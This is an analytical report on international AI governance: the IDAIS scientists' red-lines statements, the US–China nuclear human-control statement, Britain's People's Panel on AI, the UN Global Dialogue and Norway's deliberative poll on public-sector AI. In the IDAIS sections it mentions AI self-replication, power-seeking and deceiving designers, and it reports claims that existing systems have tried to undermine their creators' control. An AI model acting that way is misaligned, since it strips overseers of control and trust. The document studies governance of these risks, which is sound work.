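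The Chinese and Western scientists who met at Ditchley Park called for red lines for AI systems but did not say what they should be. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces their statement, which would require the immediate termination of any system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies. They also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

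The scientists defined five lines in Beijing five months later. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be capable of replicating or upgrading itself unless people expressly agree and take part;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons;
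- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

Three of these lines forbid an ability, so a model could cross them without doing damage. This standard is demanding because testers can fail to find an ability that a model has. The scientists put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to provide rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. But the statement sets no measure for "unduly", "substantially" or "serious", so two governments could sign it and enforce very different limits.

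In Venice the scientists proposed early-warning thresholds, set below the red lines, at which developers would face stricter checks. A developer would submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that its design was safe. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the scientists also asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". They replaced the earlier demand for a third of research budgets with a call for research funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI development.

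By 2025 the signatories saw loss of control as a risk from existing AI systems as well as future ones. In the Shanghai statement, which IDAIS summarises on its website, they said some existing systems had shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They called for an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

The London statement, printed in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), warns that within a year people with very few resources will have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to possess. It also says frontier systems can already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, which is close to the ability the Beijing statement would have banned. The London statement does not use the term "red lines". The scientists now wanted governments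 and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and, if necessary, a delayed release. Developers would check the identity of people using the most capable models and give defenders early access so they could repair flaws first.

These proposals assume that the dangerous ability will exist and are meant to control who gets it. They also focus on terrorists, criminals and lone attackers, whom Washington and Beijing both fear. That makes agreement easier but leaves out what the two governments might do to each other with the same models.

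### The nuclear statement of 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House statement affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*). China had never said this before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024).

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* makes the strongest claim of influence, saying that five years of talks with Tsinghua laid the "groundwork" for the decision. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped fund the talks, attributed the progress to the glossary, which had appeared only three months before the summit. Kahl said more cautiously that the teams had agreed on the principle and were proud the presidents had endorsed it.

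The dates are consistent with the dialogues having had some influence. In spring 2024, before the official Geneva meeting, Brookings reported that both teams believed humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The participants also had access to people in power. This evidence keeps the claim of influence plausible but does not confirm it.

But the American government did not need persuading. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* notes that the United States had committed to human control in its 2022 review of nuclear policy and sought an agreement with China when the presidents met in November 2023. China declined. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that China also stayed out of a non-binding declaration with similar language at a summit in Seoul in September 2024. The unofficial talks therefore mattered only if they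 helped to persuade the Chinese government, whose change of position became public in the two months after Seoul.

Sullivan attributes the statement to more than a year of negotiation between the governments. He calls Track II talks valuable but does not credit them with this result. He led much of the diplomacy, so he has a stake in that account, as Brookings does in its own. Neither side has published a Chinese memo or testimony from a Chinese official showing what the Tsinghua team told its government.

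The wording of the Lima statement is slight evidence that the unofficial talks influenced it. The United States, Britain and France had earlier promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, as did the wording the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on. But any negotiator trying to win over a reluctant China might have shortened the promise in the same way. The talks may have reassured some Chinese officials that the Americans were sincere, but Washington was already asking for the statement and could well have obtained one without the talks.

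Critics also doubt that the statement was worth much. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls it "low-hanging fruit", because no leader is likely to give a computer the power to start a nuclear war. Sullivan answers that it is hard to agree with Beijing on anything involving security, and that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. Both points are fair, but the statement is not a formal agreement and still permits a great deal, such as using AI to filter the warnings a president relies on. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

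### Looking for the scientists' words in policy

Matching phrases are easy to find but can be misread. In English, the scientists called AI safety "a global public good" in both 2023 and 2024. The Chinese version of the 2023 text referred only to a common global interest, while the Chinese version of the 2024 Venice text used the economists' term for a public good. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, July 2025) described AI as "an international public good".

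Despite the similar wording, the plan applies the phrase to AI itself and not to AI safety. A government that regards AI as a public good has a reason to spread it widely, while the scientists wanted to share safety methods and restrict the most dangerous systems. The plan also appeared the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, too soon for the meeting to have shaped it.

Other Chinese official statements come closer to the scientists' concerns. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American research institute that worries about extreme risks from AI, includes a call to ensure that "mankind has the ability to press the stop button". But Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, made that call in July 2023, three months before the scientists first asked for shutdown procedures, so their statement cannot have inspired it. In July 2026,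 according to Tsinghua CISS, the chair's statement at a Shanghai conference on AI urged cooperation against its abuse by terrorists and criminal networks. The London meeting had raised the same danger three months earlier, but many other people had too, so the match is only weak evidence that the meeting influenced the statement.

China has also set up a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that the Venice statement asked states to support. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions, and says Chinese leaders' immediate priority is economic growth through AI.

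The clearest Western borrowing from the Beijing statement is in an article on red lines from the World Economic Forum (2025), which cites the statement and lists unauthorised self-replication among the behaviours to forbid. This shows that the idea reached people who write about policy, but not that any government adopted it. IDAIS also reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines in 2024, but it does not name the officials, and they may only have been being polite.

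The Shanghai statement may have a better chance of influencing Chinese policy through its signatories. Two of them are from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. If the ministry later issues testing rules that resemble the statement, an evaluator could ask what those two contributed to the rules.

The renewed official dialogue offers another chance to test whether unofficial dialogues influence governments. Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to it in May 2026, and officials discussed AI during trade consultations that September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Tsinghua centre had already published proposals in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Sun wants Britain,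 France and Russia to adopt the nuclear principle and experts to discuss extending it to other strategic weapons. Researchers can compare his published proposals with any agreement the governments sign.

### Agreement among the like-minded

Scientists who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe have little reason to spend three days drafting a statement about one. The signatures of Russell and Yao show that eminent researchers working in the United States and China can agree, but not that the Pentagon or the Chinese army would. The two series also overlap, so when they reach the same conclusion, they are not two independent pieces of evidence for it. Fu Ying helped start the Brookings talks and signed three of the scientists' statements, and the Berggruen Institute funded the Brookings talks and hosted the Venice meeting.

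The gap between experts and governments may be especially wide in China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing would treat any limit on its AI as arms control, which it distrusts. American and Soviet leaders signed their first nuclear agreements only after the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them, and China's leaders have had no similar experience.

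Edelman answers that the talks rest on mutual interest and do not require trust. Neither government wants a terrorist to build a biological weapon with AI, whatever it thinks of the other. Hass adds that progress comes in jumps after meetings that seem to achieve nothing. He may be right, but anyone can say the same of a dialogue that never succeeds, and sponsors need some way to tell whether a dialogue is making progress. The organisers could help by releasing the early memos on AI failures after a delay of, say, ten years. Historians could then see whether either side's views had changed, which nobody outside the talks can judge now.

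Some Americans worry that meetings leak useful knowledge to China. Knowledge about safety and capability overlaps, so an expert who explains how to test a model for hacking skills also reveals something about how to build them. The accusation that Chinese companies copied American models by training on their outputs has made Washington more suspicious. Former officials interviewed by Chow (2026) for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* reply that talks show Washington China's advances and weaknesses. That argument holds only if the United States learns at least as much as it gives away, and China can make the same calculation. The Brookings format protects better against leaks because it uses invented scenarios and published definitions, which contain few secrets.

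Others fear that Beijing uses the talks as propaganda. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported on the Brookings webinar and the success of the glossary. In the 2026 Tsinghua collection, Xiao writes that China has repeatedly shown itself open to dialogue and that Washington needs "a shift in mindset", but does not ask the same of Beijing. Schneider had pointed out a year earlier that the United States had published policies on military AI while the American team was still waiting for comparable Chinese documents. A joint statement can make a government look cooperative without requiring it to give anything up. The organisers can reduce that risk by reporting which questions each team declined to answer alongside each agreement.

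## The People's Panel on AI and civil society at official summits

The Ashby Workshops, the Senate forums, the Minerva Dialogues and the Chinese–Western talks all chose their participants for expertise or position. The People's Panel on AI, held in the autumn of 2023, instead had a dozen members chosen by lot. Connected by Data, a small British nonprofit that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data and AI, brought them to London for a week to listen to experts on AI and asked them for a verdict.

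The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists the participants as governments, leading AI companies, civil society and academia. Campaign groups therefore had some seats, but the list does not include people with no professional stake in AI. The consultancy Milltown Partners ran a separate programme of events, the AI Fringe, in the same week. Its organisers wanted to look beyond frontier AI and give a platform to communities that seldom had one, but they drew mainly on industry, academia and civil society, which all tend to send professionals.

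Only weeks before the summit, Connected by Data suggested involving the public. The idea came from a podcast about citizens' juries and Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI*. In Oregon, randomly chosen voters question both sides of a ballot measure and write a short statement for other voters before the vote. The London panel would write for governments and companies that had not asked for its advice and did not have to respond.

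### Four days in London

Four organisations supported the panel: the Mozilla Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research body that studies data and AI), a Cambridge centre for ethics and science, and a programme that promotes AI in research. Connected by Data left the moderating to Hopkins Van Mil, a firm that specialises in public deliberation. Connected by Data already had views on how the public should be involved, and a moderator who shared those views could have steered the group towards them.

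The organisers had six weeks to design and run the panel. Henrietta Hopkins, who directs the facilitation firm, feared that this was too little time for proper deliberation. She said afterwards that she had kept strictly to the principles of deliberation and that the speed had created momentum. She now wants to use "lightning deliberation" elsewhere, so she has a professional interest in its success.

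The members first met for two hours on Zoom. The following week they spent four days in London, where they questioned expert witnesses, tried out generative AI tools and attended Fringe sessions. They also talked one to one with scientists at an event called the Hopes and Fears Lab. Early on they asked how companies protect privacy and what data they use to train models. They also discussed whether to build public trust through a communications campaign or an open conversation. Later in the week they turned to what government, industry, academia and civil society should do, and on the Friday they presented seven recommendations to an audience in the room and online.

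Twelve people joined the first Zoom meeting, but Connected by Data (2024) counts eleven in its later account, so one member seems to have dropped out. The panel's members followed the news from Bletchley but did not attend the summit, and they judged the debate from what they heard at the Fringe.

### What the panel wanted

The panel's first recommendation was a global governing body for AI. It would bring together citizens, impartial experts and governments from across the world, and ensure that cooperation between regulators included poorer countries (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). The second was a British system of AI governance that included citizens. These two recommendations bear most directly on oversight. The first specifies who should take part in the global body but not what the body could do if a developer ignored it.

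Other recommendations covered public awareness of AI and a safe transition for workers. One listener at the verdict session praised the proposal on work for being specific about training and taxes. The fifth recommendation was to continue a national conversation on AI and keep the panel as part of it.

The members also drew red lines, summarised in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (Davies, 2023). They ruled out AI that increases inequality or division, profiling that undermines equality, and the abuse of personal data. They did not want AI to replace people where human contact is best for society, or in critical roles such as judge and juror. The Catholic participant who asked Reid Hoffman about a right to be judged by humans had the same worry.

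Four months later, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing drew very different lines. Theirs concern what a system does or can do, such as copying itself without permission, whereas the panel's concern how people and institutions use one. A legislature could enforce the panel's line on judges fairly easily, because a court either uses software to decide cases or does not. The line on inequality would be much harder to apply, because wages and wealth change for many reasons and a regulator would have to show how much of the change a particular system caused.

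### What the evaluation could measure

The Ada Lovelace Institute paid for an independent evaluation by Anna Beckett. As part of it, Connected by Data asked readers of its daily bulletin to complete an anonymous survey on the day of the verdict. Those readers had chosen to follow the panel, so they were probably friendlier to it than the average official or engineer. A survey of people at Bletchley who had never heard of the panel would have been a stricter test of its reach.

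Beckett was due to finish the evaluation about three weeks after the verdict. That was early enough to record fresh impressions, but too soon to establish whether the recommendations had influenced policy, because governments take longer than that to change it.

The evaluation was also less independent than the label implies. The evaluation's funder had supported the panel and had a member on its advisory group. Beckett later became an associate of Connected by Data and ran the panel's successor for it. Neither fact shows bias, and few people in Britain do this kind of work, but those best placed to judge the method also hoped it would be used more.

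Connected by Data concluded that the panel proved the public can understand AI quickly and at relatively little cost. The members' accounts give this some support. Janet, a panel member, said that members woke at three in the morning to write down questions for the next day, and that several called the week life-changing. When a speaker suggested that ordinary citizens could not understand the technology, she thought the panel could still ask what it was worth and whether society wanted it.

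Her answer is good, but it changes what the panel needed to understand. A person can ask whether society wants automated benefit decisions without knowing how a neural network works. Judging whether a company's safety test is any good is harder, and enthusiasm doesn't show whether someone can do it. The organisers could have checked members' understanding with a factual quiz before and after the week, or by giving them a misleading safety claim and seeing whether they spotted the flaw.

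The evidence that the members gained confidence is stronger, because it rests on what they did. Most committed to further involvement within two weeks. Janet and another member, Sharif, opened a conference held by the technology trade association techUK that December, and Margaret Colling, a retired librarian, was still campaigning on AI more than two years later. They may have been unusually willing to speak in public to begin with, but none had planned to become a spokesperson for public involvement in AI.

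Some of the experts who listened said the panel had affected them too. One found it humbling to hear people ask about a job, a school or a disabled neighbour, and realised how deep in technical detail specialists had got. Richard Milne, of the Cambridge centre that ran the Hopes and Fears Lab, noticed that listeners were often surprised by how perceptive the questions were. The panel affected technologists in a way that the Senate forums with their chief executives were unlikely to, but these listeners had chosen to attend a session on public opinion.

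There was little evidence that the panel influenced policy. In mid-November 2023 Davies asked readers to tell him where people were using or citing its work, and gave only one example, an environmental charity's write-up of an event on AI and climate change. At a review the following March, the organisers spoke of a continuing "ripple effect" on policy discussions, but conceded that such a panel may give the public a voice among policymakers without giving it any part in the decision.

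### What twelve people can represent

A group of twelve is too small to measure public opinion. If the country were evenly split on licensing AI developers, the share in favour among twelve randomly chosen people would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. The panel could easily have had eight members in favour, or eight against.

A small panel can also leave groups out. If a minority makes up a tenth of the population, the chance that twelve random draws miss it completely is 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent. Organisers can reserve places to prevent this, for example by balancing age, sex and ethnicity, but a small panel has too few places to cover every combination. Davies describes the members as drawn from across England, so Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no one on a panel that made recommendations for the whole United Kingdom.

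Who came depended partly on chance, but the lottery could only draw from people willing to spend four days on AI. Colling came across the opportunity to join while volunteering in her local tea shop, according to the University of Sheffield.

A small panel is more useful for finding out what people care about, and why, once they have had time to think. Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute argued at the March review that surveys can record the attitudes of large numbers of people, while deliberation suits questions that involve trade-offs. Twelve people can raise a sound objection that engineers have missed, since only one of them has to think of it. Showing how discussion changes opinion in general takes a larger sample and a control group like the one in Norway's Deliberative Poll on AI in public services.

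The panel's verdict therefore deserved a reasoned answer from government, but the panel could not claim a mandate. An official who disagreed with the proposal for a global body would have had to explain why, and could not fairly have said that the public opposed it.

### Keeping the panel going

The request to retain the panel is the recommendation whose outcome is easiest to check. The members kept meeting monthly on Zoom, which the organisers had not planned for. In Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024), the staff committed their time until the end of March 2024 and appealed for sponsors. The project's web page still describes the staff as exploring ways to sustain the panel.

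Public Voices in AI, a publicly funded research project at the University of Sheffield, later commissioned Connected by Data to run a six-person advisory panel, a successor of a kind to the People's Panel. According to Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI*, the panel met online from July 2024 to February 2025 and mainly advised the project's researchers. At one of its six meetings, government officials sought comments on early designs for a new digital centre of government. The organisers recruited people who had already taken part in public discussions of AI, including some from the original panel. Experienced members need less introduction, but they become less like the general public with each meeting they attend. The members later wrote in Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025) that they were still not technology experts but were experts in their own lives.

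The call for public awareness has gone further. In April 2026 Sheffield researchers launched Let's Talk AI, which explains AI through comic strips on social media and at bus stops. Colling suggested the bus stops because she wanted to reach people who would never attend a conference or a webinar. Susan Oman, who leads the campaign, says it clearly grew out of the 2023 panel. Colling's involvement in both supports that claim, though the campaign also drew on six months of research and community workshops. It is a pilot in three places, funded by a research council, and both women have called on the government to adopt it nationally.

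Colling's view, as a librarian, that information should be for everyone is only distantly related to regulating AI developers. Other recommendations came closer to oversight, but Britain still has no standing body of citizens with a say over AI. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh recently argued for one again in *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, citing a 2025 survey in which 60 per cent of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

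The organisers have done better. Officials still seem to find it easier to give a permanent seat to a specialist in public involvement than to members of the public. Jeni Tennison, who founded Connected by Data, chairs an expert panel that advises the Government Digital Service (GDS) on responsible AI. A minister attended the panel's first meeting in March 2026, according to GDS's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*. Tennison has argued for years that everyone should share in decisions about AI, most directly in *Let's give people power over AI*, written with Davies, and as chair she can press that case.

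### A seat for every country

The panel's wish for a global body also went unmet, but in 2025 the United Nations General Assembly established a global forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which does not regulate anyone. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* describes it as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing lessons, with some sessions for governments and some that also include companies, researchers and civil society. Nothing suggests that the London panel helped create it, and many governments and campaigners had wanted something similar.

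The best argument for the forum is that most countries have no alternative. The unofficial talks between Chinese and Western experts concern the two states with the most advanced AI, and small countries cannot join them. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in a statement published by ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency, that the Dialogue gave every country a seat at the table for the first time. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of the research group Digital Futures Lab call the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other avenues for cooperation are closing.

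Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, put attendance at 2,200 participants and more than 100 countries the day after it closed. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives larger figures, with over 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. The organisers also invited written submissions, held consultations online and in several regions, and tried to fund travel for people who could not afford it.

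Such numbers make conversation difficult. If each of 163 delegations spoke for three minutes, their statements would fill more than eight hours of a two-day meeting. If 3,000 people shared two eight-hour days equally, each would have about 19 seconds. Letting every country speak therefore leaves little time for replies.

At the end of July, five coalitions of civil society groups published their joint assessment in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs and called the Dialogue a welcome beginning. But they found that other participants had few opportunities to engage directly with governments, that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a role, and that attention to human rights varied between themes.

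Their practical requests suggest what taking part was like. They asked the UN to help people from poorer countries get visas, to tell speakers clearly when they were on the list, and to settle any panel changes at least two weeks ahead. They also wanted a fair share of speaking places in the plenary sessions. An organisation that learns late whether it will speak has little time to consult the people it represents, and a campaigner without a visa cannot speak in person.

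### The meeting on 8 July

The day after the Dialogue, 180 people met at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, to review it and plan for the next one. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) breaks down the attendance.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Civil society | 70 |
| Standards bodies and foundations | 39 |
| Academics | 24 |
| Government representatives | 19 |
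| Industry | 17 |
| Think tanks | 11 |

Only a fifth of the participants came from governments and companies, the groups present with the most power to change how developers behave. Most of the others already believed that outsiders should have more say, so their agreement on that point is unsurprising. Their accounts of how they were treated during the process are more informative, since they had just been through it.

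Both co-chairs answered questions. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, acknowledged that Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers, and urged civil society to organise deliberately to bring them next time. Tammsaar hoped the second Dialogue would be more substantial and produce practical results. Hosts rarely admit to gaps two days after the opening, and López's admission makes the complaints more credible.

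Participants then split into four groups under the Chatham House Rule. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026), several civil society organisations said they had been given no chance to engage and found some of the consultations "more monologue than dialogue". They wanted to know how the organisers selected contributors and what they did with the contributions. One group remarked that the communities most affected by AI, and the people whose data trains it, were largely absent.

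The groups also proposed rules. One wanted governments to agree on a minimum set of prohibited uses, starting with AI-made child abuse material, and countries to sign up within a year. It argued that developers should have a duty to build systems people can control, and that large companies should move from voluntary promises to legal obligations. It also claimed that frontier laboratories often welcome outside pressure, because their staff can use it to justify changes they already want. At the launch of the pope's encyclical, Chris Olah asked for outside critics, which fits this claim.

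Across the day, the participants concluded that there was "little clarity on how stakeholder inputs actually shape outcomes". Some input may well have influenced delegates, but neither the people who supplied it nor anyone who wanted to hold the organisers to account could tell whether it had.

The published accounts of 8 July leave out who said what, as the Chatham House Rule requires, so readers can't tell whether a proposal came from one campaigner or had the support of the few officials present.

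### How input could be traced

One way to check whether the five coalitions influenced the co-chairs' official summary is to compare it with the requests in their joint assessment. They had asked for the summary to state that international human rights law already applies to the design, sale and use of AI. They also wanted it to list uses that might need a ban or a moratorium, including mass biometric surveillance and social scoring, and to take a precautionary approach as the baseline. CADE reports that the recurring themes of the published summary include human rights, the protection of children, capacity building and international cooperation. Overlap in such broad themes is weak evidence of influence, because UN documents on technology usually mention them. A list of possible bans that followed the coalitions' wording would be much stronger evidence.

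A simpler remedy would be for the organisers to publish each proposal they received and say where they had used it, or why they had not. Some governments already answer consultations in roughly this way. With more than 1,000 organisations taking part, the UN would have to group similar proposals and some detail would be lost, but a group that had spent months on a submission would still get more of a response than it does now.

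One of Connected by Data's later projects shows why it matters who receives the public's views. In the autumn of 2025, more than 1,000 students in 23 schools and other settings discussed generative AI in education, using materials that the organisation had designed with support from the Department for Education. The following January, the department published new safety standards for AI products in schools. Fay Skevington, an official there, says in Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26* that the students' views directly informed the standards. Her department helped pay for the exercise, and a list of the clauses the students changed would be better evidence. But the department was already writing a document when it asked for the students' views, whereas the 2023 panel had no such recipient for its verdict.

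Connected by Data and the Ada Lovelace Institute have since worked with Sheffield researchers and the ISWE Foundation, which promotes citizens' assemblies, on a plan to give the public a regular route into the UN process. They published the plan, called a Citizens' Track, on the opening day of the Dialogue. It would support hundreds of community assemblies around the world, each adapted to local customs. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In the Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes a "docking point" that would connect the assemblies to official decision-making and let the two sides respond to each other.

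This would deal with two of the London panel's weaknesses, its size and its isolation. Hundreds of assemblies could reach people whom a panel of a dozen, meeting for a week in London, could not, although their members would not be a random sample unless someone chose them by lot. The docking point is harder, because campaigners can build only their side of it, and it will work only if governments or UN officials agree to receive the assemblies' proposals and respond to them. Diana Mosquera, who runs the Latin American organisation Diversa, makes the related point in *Participation Doesn't End When the Room Closes* (2026) that participation starts long before the meeting and has to continue after it.

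The planners hope to have docking points ready for the second Dialogue in New York and an AI summit in Geneva, both in 2027. They still have to find the money, and they want much of it to come from local sources so that the assemblies stay independent. They will also need new people to run the work, because Connected by Data has begun planning for its closure.

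## Norway's Deliberative Poll on AI in public services

In June and September 2022, 207 Norwegians took part in an online Deliberative Poll. Of these, 118 discussed whether the state should use AI in three kinds of decision. The other 89 discussed carbon capture and storage and served as the control group. Everyone answered the same questions about AI before and after the discussions. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, found that the people who discussed AI said they knew more about it afterwards and had become more supportive of using it.

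The control group makes this stronger evidence than a survey of participants alone. The study also bears on whether informing people about AI persuades them to accept it, which matters to anyone who organises such meetings. A campaigner may hope that informed citizens will demand tighter rules, while an agency or a company may hope that they will worry less.

### Three decisions and a five-hour day

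Norwegian officials made all three decisions without AI. Staff at the welfare agency, NAV, choose which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work. A model that predicted how long each person would be away could help them choose. Case managers at another agency decide which municipality each refugee will live in. Other officials decide whether to release prisoners on parole, a task for which some countries use software that predicts reoffending. Arnesen notes in *Enhancing public sector AI* that such software is controversial.

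Participants received briefing material on their topic before meeting in small groups on a video platform built at Stanford University. James Fishkin, who invented the Deliberative Poll and co-wrote the study, leads the Stanford laboratory that helped create the platform. It has no human moderator and does not correct false statements. Its designers, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, explain in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) that it runs a queue of speakers, limits monologues, prompts quiet members and displays arguments that the organisers approved in advance.

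Each group voted on two questions for a panel of experts, and a member of the research team put the most popular ones to the panel. The groups then repeated this process with new points to discuss. The event lasted five hours and ended with participants retaking a survey they had already completed.

### How far opinion moved

Participants rated their support for each use from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as the neutral point. On using AI to choose whom to invite to a sick-leave meeting, the AI group's average rose from 4.315 to 5.174. The carbon group's average rose from 4.000 to 4.060. The effect of discussing AI is the first change minus the second:

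(5.174 − 4.315) − (4.060 − 4.000) = 0.799 points.

The researchers' own model gives an estimate of 0.85, apparently because it leaves out people who skipped any of the three questions. The standard error is 0.278, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.4 points. The effect could be quite small or very large, but it is unlikely to be zero. The average participant moved from roughly neutral to somewhat supporting the idea.

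| Use of AI | AI group, before and after | Carbon group, before and after | Estimated effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to invite to a sick-leave meeting | 4.32, 5.17 | 4.00, 4.06 | 0.85 (0.31 to 1.40) |
| Placing refugees | 4.28, 5.22 | 4.19, 4.26 | 0.94 (0.46 to 1.42) |
| Granting parole | 3.58, 4.49 | 3.49, 3.42 | 1.00 (0.37 to 1.63) |

These figures come from the study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024). The labels for refugees and parole seem to be swapped in its regression table, and they are switched back here because the starting averages match only that way. The model also appears to treat every answer as independent. Accounting for people in the same small group hearing the same arguments would widen the intervals, while accounting for each person answering twice would narrow them.

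The evidence on knowledge is weaker. Participants rated their own knowledge on a five-step scale. After subtracting the change in the carbon group's ratings, the increase was 0.38 of a step for AI in general, 0.52 for how Norway places refugees and 0.48 for how NAV chooses people for its meetings. A rough calculation from the published averages and their spread gives an interval of about 0.1 to 0.7 for the first increase. The intervals for the other two start at about 0.1 or 0.2 and end at about 0.9. The researchers did not ask about knowledge of parole.

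Nobody took a test, so these figures measure only how well informed people felt. Comparing participants with the control group does not solve this problem, because the control group had no reason to feel better informed about AI.

### Who accepted the invitation

The researchers drew 24,001 names from the national population registry and recruited fewer than one in a hundred of them. Norway's public records allowed an unusually good check on how closely the participants matched the full sample. They were similar in sex, income and place of birth, but 61 per cent had higher education, compared with 37 per cent of everyone drawn. They were also more likely to have voted in 2021 (81 per cent compared with 69), and only 9 per cent were over 70, compared with 16 per cent.

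The estimates barely changed when the researchers weighted the answers to match the population by age, sex and county. They did not weight by education, so this check does not show how people with less education would have responded. On its website, *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, the publicly funded fAIrgov project behind the poll summarises a related study of recruitment. The study found that young people and immigrants, who often don't vote, were well represented even without quotas, and that higher payment made people more willing to come.

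The low acceptance rate limits how far the result applies to other Norwegians, but it does not explain the difference between the two groups, because everyone in both had agreed to spend a day discussing policy online. The carbon group is a better control than people who did not take part, since its members also met strangers, questioned experts and perhaps enjoyed themselves.

The two groups were also similar at the start. The researchers tested 18 coefficients, covering characteristics such as age, county, education and trust. Only self-rated knowledge of AI differed significantly, and chance alone would produce about one such difference. However, people learned their topic from the briefing material before the day, so some of those assigned to carbon capture may have lost interest and stayed away. That would have made the groups less comparable, and it might also explain why one is a third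 larger than the other.

### Whether information did the persuading

The experiment shows that a day of discussing AI raised both self-rated knowledge and support, but not that the knowledge caused the support. The AI group had briefing material, discussions and answers from experts, any of which could have changed their minds. An engaging expert who likes AI, for example, can make listeners feel both informed and favourable towards it.

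One-sided material could have had the same effect. Arnesen advises organisers to strive for balanced information and a diverse set of experts, but that doesn't prove his own event had them. The researchers offer anonymised transcripts of the group discussions and expert sessions on request, so a sceptic could check how much time the experts spent on discrimination and error in parole software, and who raised those subjects.

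Support rose by nearly the same amount for all three uses, although deciding whether to keep someone in prison is far more serious than deciding whom to invite to a meeting. That looks more like a general rise in support for AI than a separate judgement of each use. But participants still distinguished between the uses, rating parole about 0.7 points below the other two at the end.

Another Norwegian experiment suggests that discussing a technology does not necessarily make people favour it. Tvinnereim, Andersen and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative polling increases non-expert confidence in assessments about carbon dioxide removal technologies*, also recruited people by random draw and compared them with a control group. They found that discussion improved people's opinion of one technology by 0.29 points on a four-point scale and had no significant effect on their opinion of the other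 four. It did make people readier to judge the technologies, cutting the number of "do not know" and "no opinion" answers by 71 per cent.

The automated moderator is an unlikely cause. Gelauff and colleagues describe a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform with the automated moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups.

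To test whether information alone persuades people, researchers would have to give one group only the briefing material and another the full day, and perhaps also vary the experts. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites earlier experiments that separated parts of the Deliberative Poll like this. The Norwegian poll was too small for such an experiment, because splitting 118 people into three or four groups would have left very wide margins of error.

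Larger Norwegian surveys are consistent with a link between knowledge of AI and support for it, but they cannot show whether one causes the other. The fAIrgov team surveyed 4,206 citizens, 1,898 elected politicians and 2,979 public administrators. Administrators reported the most knowledge of AI and gave the most support to using it to place refugees, while citizens were the most sceptical. Administrators may support AI because they understand it, or because it would do some of their work while citizens would be affected by its mistakes. In another of the project's experiments, with 4,569 participants, people thought public servants who used AI were less warm and less competent, so a person can support an agency's use of AI and still dislike dealing with an official who relies on it.

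No one knows how long the change in participants' opinions lasted, because they answered the second survey before they logged off. The poll also took place before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. By 2023 Norwegians in general rated their knowledge of AI higher than they had in 2021, so a day of discussion might now have a different effect on people who use chatbots every week.
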